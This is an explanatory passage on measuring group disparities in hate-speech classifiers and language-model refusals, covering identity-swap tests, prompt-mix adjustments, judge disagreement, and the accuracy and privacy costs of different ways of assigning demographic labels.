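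Hy4 Preview missed 27 more of the 325 sentences for women than for the average other group, a gap of 8.3 points (95 percent interval 5.4 to 11.2). DeepSeek Flash had a gap of 4.4 points (95 percent interval 2.3 to 6.6). The wording was the same for every group, so easier or harder sentences can't explain these gaps.

HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected trait, but adding it to the instructions did not solve the problem. The excess for women fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 Preview's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A written policy can therefore create a disparity without any change to the training data.

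GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4 percent of all harmless HateCheck sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 harmless sentences it flagged about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the 96 harmless templates that all groups shared, the excess false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, or three to four sentences. Its true size is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Most other false-positive gaps also shrank towards zero when groups were compared on the same wording.

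The larger gap could still cause harm. People do use reclaimed slurs, and a person whose friendly post is removed is no better off because the classifier would have treated the same word equally in another group's sentence. An identity-swap test removes real differences in how people speak, so it can hide the errors that affect a group most. If it changes only a group's name, it can't detect a dialect problem at all.

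The uncontrolled figure depends on how many reclaimed slurs HateCheck's builders chose to include, so it isn't a realistic error rate either. Suppose a classifier flags half of the harmless sentences that contain reclaimed slurs and 2 percent of the other harmless sentences. Its false-positive rate is 11.6 percent if a fifth of the harmless sentences contain reclaimed slurs, but 2.5 percent if one in 100 does. An auditor needs the identity-swap test to learn whether a group's name changes the decision, and a random sample of real posts to learn how often errors affect the group.

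Swapping the group named in a sentence can also make it sound unnatural or change its meaning. Hy4 Preview classified a sentence against letting more immigrants into government as a political opinion, while HateCheck labels it as hate whichever group it names. Some people would defend the model's distinction. Wang and Song acknowledge that templates lack the ambiguity and context of real posts. They also tested only models from Chinese companies, and only in English.

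When an auditor can't give every group the same sentences, a simple adjustment can at least equalise the proportions of harmful and harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested how often 21 open language models refused to answer toxic and benign prompts. One of their datasets was ToxiGen, in which some groups appear more often in toxic prompts than others. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so those groups would have higher refusal rates even if their names had no effect. The researchers therefore calculated

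adjusted rate = refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts × toxic share of the whole dataset + refusal rate on its benign prompts × benign share of the whole dataset

If 60 percent of a group's prompts are toxic, and a model refuses 30 percent of those and 10 percent of the benign ones, the group's raw refusal rate is 22 percent. If half of the whole dataset is toxic, adjusting the group's rate to that mix gives 20 percent. The 2-point difference comes from the group's higher share of toxic prompts.

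The adjustment made little difference. The largest change in the detailed results was 1.16 points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disabilities. The text gives a change of 2.16 points for the Teuken model, but the detailed results show no more than 0.88 for it. The adjustment can't correct for differences within the toxic prompts, such as cruder insults against one group than another.

Al Hasan and Biswas's figures don't support their conclusion that models generally protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata, an Indian model, gave harmful answers to 9 percent of prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. But DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to only 0.05 percent of prompts about mental disability, compared with 0.59 percent of those about Jewish people. Llama-3.1-8B had its highest rate for prompts about women.

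The choice of judge mattered more than many of these differences. Two language models graded the answers, and one rated 0.11 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as harmful while the other rated 1.12 percent as harmful. They agreed much more closely on refusals. A small gap between groups in harmful answers may therefore reflect how the judge treats borderline cases.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

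All these comparisons require a group label for each item. An auditor can often tell from the text which group a comment mentions or targets, without collecting personal data. But labeling a comment by its author's group requires personal information that the author usually hasn't stated.

| Method | Main source of error | Main privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Many don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest | The organisation holds sensitive data that it could leak or reuse |
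| Judging by appearance | Observers are often wrong, and some traits are invisible | Strangers assign people an identity without asking them |
| Predicting from names, dialect or faces | Predictions are less accurate for some groups | A prediction can expose a trait that someone keeps private |
| Using only aggregates | Mixed areas blur differences, and added noise can swamp small groups | Lower, because nobody has to store a label for each person |

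Asking people which demographic groups they belong to usually gives the most accurate labels. LinkedIn and YouTube both offer voluntary surveys, and YouTube said it would use the answers to look at how its systems treat content from different communities. But *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that response rates tend to be low. Some communities answer less often because earlier data collections harmed them.

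Collecting group labels by survey can hide a disparity when authors who distrust the platform are less likely to respond. Suppose half of a group's harmless comments come from authors who trust the platform, with a false-positive rate of 4 percent, and half from authors who distrust it, with a rate of 12 percent. The group's true rate is 8 percent. If half of the trusting authors answer the survey but only a tenth of the others do, the measured rate is 5.3 percent.

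People also have reason to worry about what happens to their answers. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) reports that far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. Government agencies may request data that a company collected for a fairness check.

Having observers assign labels produces a more complete dataset. In health care, however, their labels have differed from people's own descriptions in up to 66 percent of cases, according to Bogen. Observers can't see someone's sexual orientation, gender identity or many disabilities. Perceived race is still sometimes the better measure. An image filter responds to how a person looks, so its auditor may learn more from apparent skin tone than from a survey answer. The survey answer is better for studying discrimination that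 depends on how people identify or what they have experienced. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that perceived and self-reported labels can give very different results for the same system.

Companies often predict group membership because doing so is cheap. A method common in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of their neighbourhood. In an example from Bogen, it gives someone a 73 percent chance of being white, 22 percent of being Black, 4 percent of being Asian or Pacific Islander and 1 percent of being Hispanic. Some organisations use these probabilities directly. Others, including Meta, put each person in the most likely category if that probability exceeds a threshold, so this person would count simply as white.

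Random mistakes in group labels make a disparity look smaller. If the true false-positive rates are 5 percent for group A and 10 percent for group B, and a fifth of the people labelled as each group belong to the other, the measured rates are 6 and 9 percent, so the measured gap is 3 points instead of 5.

Mistakes in group labels can exaggerate a gap in error rates when they are related to the classifier's own errors. For example, software that recognises African American English relies partly on words that toxicity classifiers also tend to flag, which may have widened the dialect gap that Sap and colleagues found. Group labels predicted from faces can also be wrong most often for one group, as the 2018 audit of gender classifiers found.

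A prediction can harm someone even if it is correct, for example by revealing that a person is gay in a country that punishes homosexuality. Bogen advises extreme caution with traits that others can't observe.

An auditor can avoid labelling individuals by comparing places. Researchers at Twitter used the racial makeup of users' counties to look for bias in the company's timeline, and reported their results as differences between counties, not between Black and white users. Comparing places also shrinks the measured gap. If the false-positive rate is 10 percent for group B and 5 percent for other users, a county where 60 percent of users belong to group B would have a rate of 8 percent, and one where 20 percent do would have a rate of 6 percent. The 5-point gap between groups would appear as a 2-point gap between counties.

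Organisations can also calculate totals for each group without keeping individual labels, as Meta did with its predictions of race. Similarly, Brazilian police gave researchers only summary statistics about abuse imagery. Adding random noise to the totals gives more protection, but it makes measured error rates less reliable for small groups. For example, two groups might each have 5 percent of their harmless comments wrongly flagged, one with 100 flags among 2,000 comments and the other with 5 among 100. If the noise changes each count of wrongful flags by up to 20, the measured rate will be between 4 and 6 percent for the first group, but could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent for the second.

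Some auditors leave out small groups. New York City's law on automated hiring tools lets them exclude any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which can remove Indigenous people and many combinations of race and sex from the results.

Developers can also search for clusters of people with unusually high error rates without sorting people by demographic group. Amazon researchers did this to find speakers whose speech the Alexa voice assistant recognized poorly. Developers can then improve the service for those people, but they can't tell whether the errors fall mainly on a particular ethnic group or sex.

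Combining methods of labelling groups can reveal errors that one method would miss. Meta paid a panel of users to state their race and used the answers to check its predictions from names and places. A moderation service could do the same with a few thousand volunteers, then use the labelling errors it finds to correct its estimates for everyone else. The volunteers would have to resemble the other users. The service would also have to check the labels separately for harmless and harmful comments, because the labelling errors may differ between them.
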